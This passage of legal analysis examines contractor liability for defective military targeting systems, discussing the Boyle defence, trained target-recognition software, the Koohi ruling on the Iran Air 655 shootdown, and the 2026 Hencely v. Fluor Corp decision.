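The first row describes a bad requirement that engineers implemented faithfully. The contractor is best protected from liability when it builds exactly what the government approved, even if the result is dangerous. It has to warn only of dangers it knows about, so a contractor that never surveys civilian radars has nothing to disclose. Criminal law has a similar weakness, since a programmer who asks no questions is at most negligent, while a memo describing a danger could become evidence against the manager who ignored it. A contractual duty to search for false assumptions would help, because skipping the search would breach the contract.

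Contractors that train software to recognize targets may have less protection from liability than those that write explicit targeting rules. Officials can approve a written rule, such as a frequency tolerance in megahertz, but nobody can write out what a trained detector responds to. A contract that requires only that the detector find 95 percent of launchers resembles an order for an air conditioner with a given cooling capacity, which leaves the design to the manufacturer. The contractor could reply that officials approved the training pictures and test results, and courts would have to decide whether that was precise enough. The Pentagon is also moving towards software that changes every few weeks, and each version may need its own approval.

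### Iran Air 655 in the American courts

Relatives of some of the passengers sued the United States for operating the Vincennes negligently and the makers of Aegis for designing it defectively. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ended both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The judges first rejected the argument that courts may not examine military decisions at all. But the law that allows people to sue the federal government makes an exception for combat "during time of war", and they held that this covered the undeclared fighting with Iran. They wrote that the exception would apply "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and it made no difference whether the crew had acted carefully.

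Although the manufacturers did not share the government's immunity, the judges held that the combat exception also barred the claims against them, because in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom authorised military force is directed. Aegis was partly meant to protect American sailors, but not the enemy or people associated with the enemy. The judges noted that the airliner had taken off from an airport shared with the Iranian military, had flown near a combat zone, and had not told the ship that it was civilian.

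This reasoning protects manufacturers more broadly than the Boyle defence. The court ruled against the relatives without deciding whether the Navy had approved precise specifications or whether RCA had disclosed the dangers. The families of the two technicians at the weather radar would probably face the same obstacle, even if the contractor had chosen the tolerance itself. They could argue that nobody had directed force at the radar, since the commander had named only a class of target, but this would be difficult to win because the judges in Koohi expressly included unintended targets.

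The U.S. Supreme Court made the manufacturers' position less secure in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A former soldier had sued a contractor over a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for one of the contractor's subcontractors, and the Army had found that the contractor failed to supervise him as the Army had instructed. The Court allowed the claim to continue by six votes to three. It rejected a general bar on suits arising from combat, and held that the government's interest in its combat decisions could block a claim only if the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own. The dissenting justices feared that contractors would have to weigh a commander's needs against what a jury might decide years later.

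The Court did not mention Koohi, and the result in that case may survive because the Navy itself decided to fire at the airliner. But if the families sued today over the display's lack of an altitude indicator, RCA could say that the Navy had approved a specification without one. The families could reply that the Navy had never considered the indicator, that RCA's managers had rejected it, and that the Navy's review had consisted of one meeting of a few hours. A court would then have to decide whether the Navy had chosen that display or had failed to notice that the indicator was missing.
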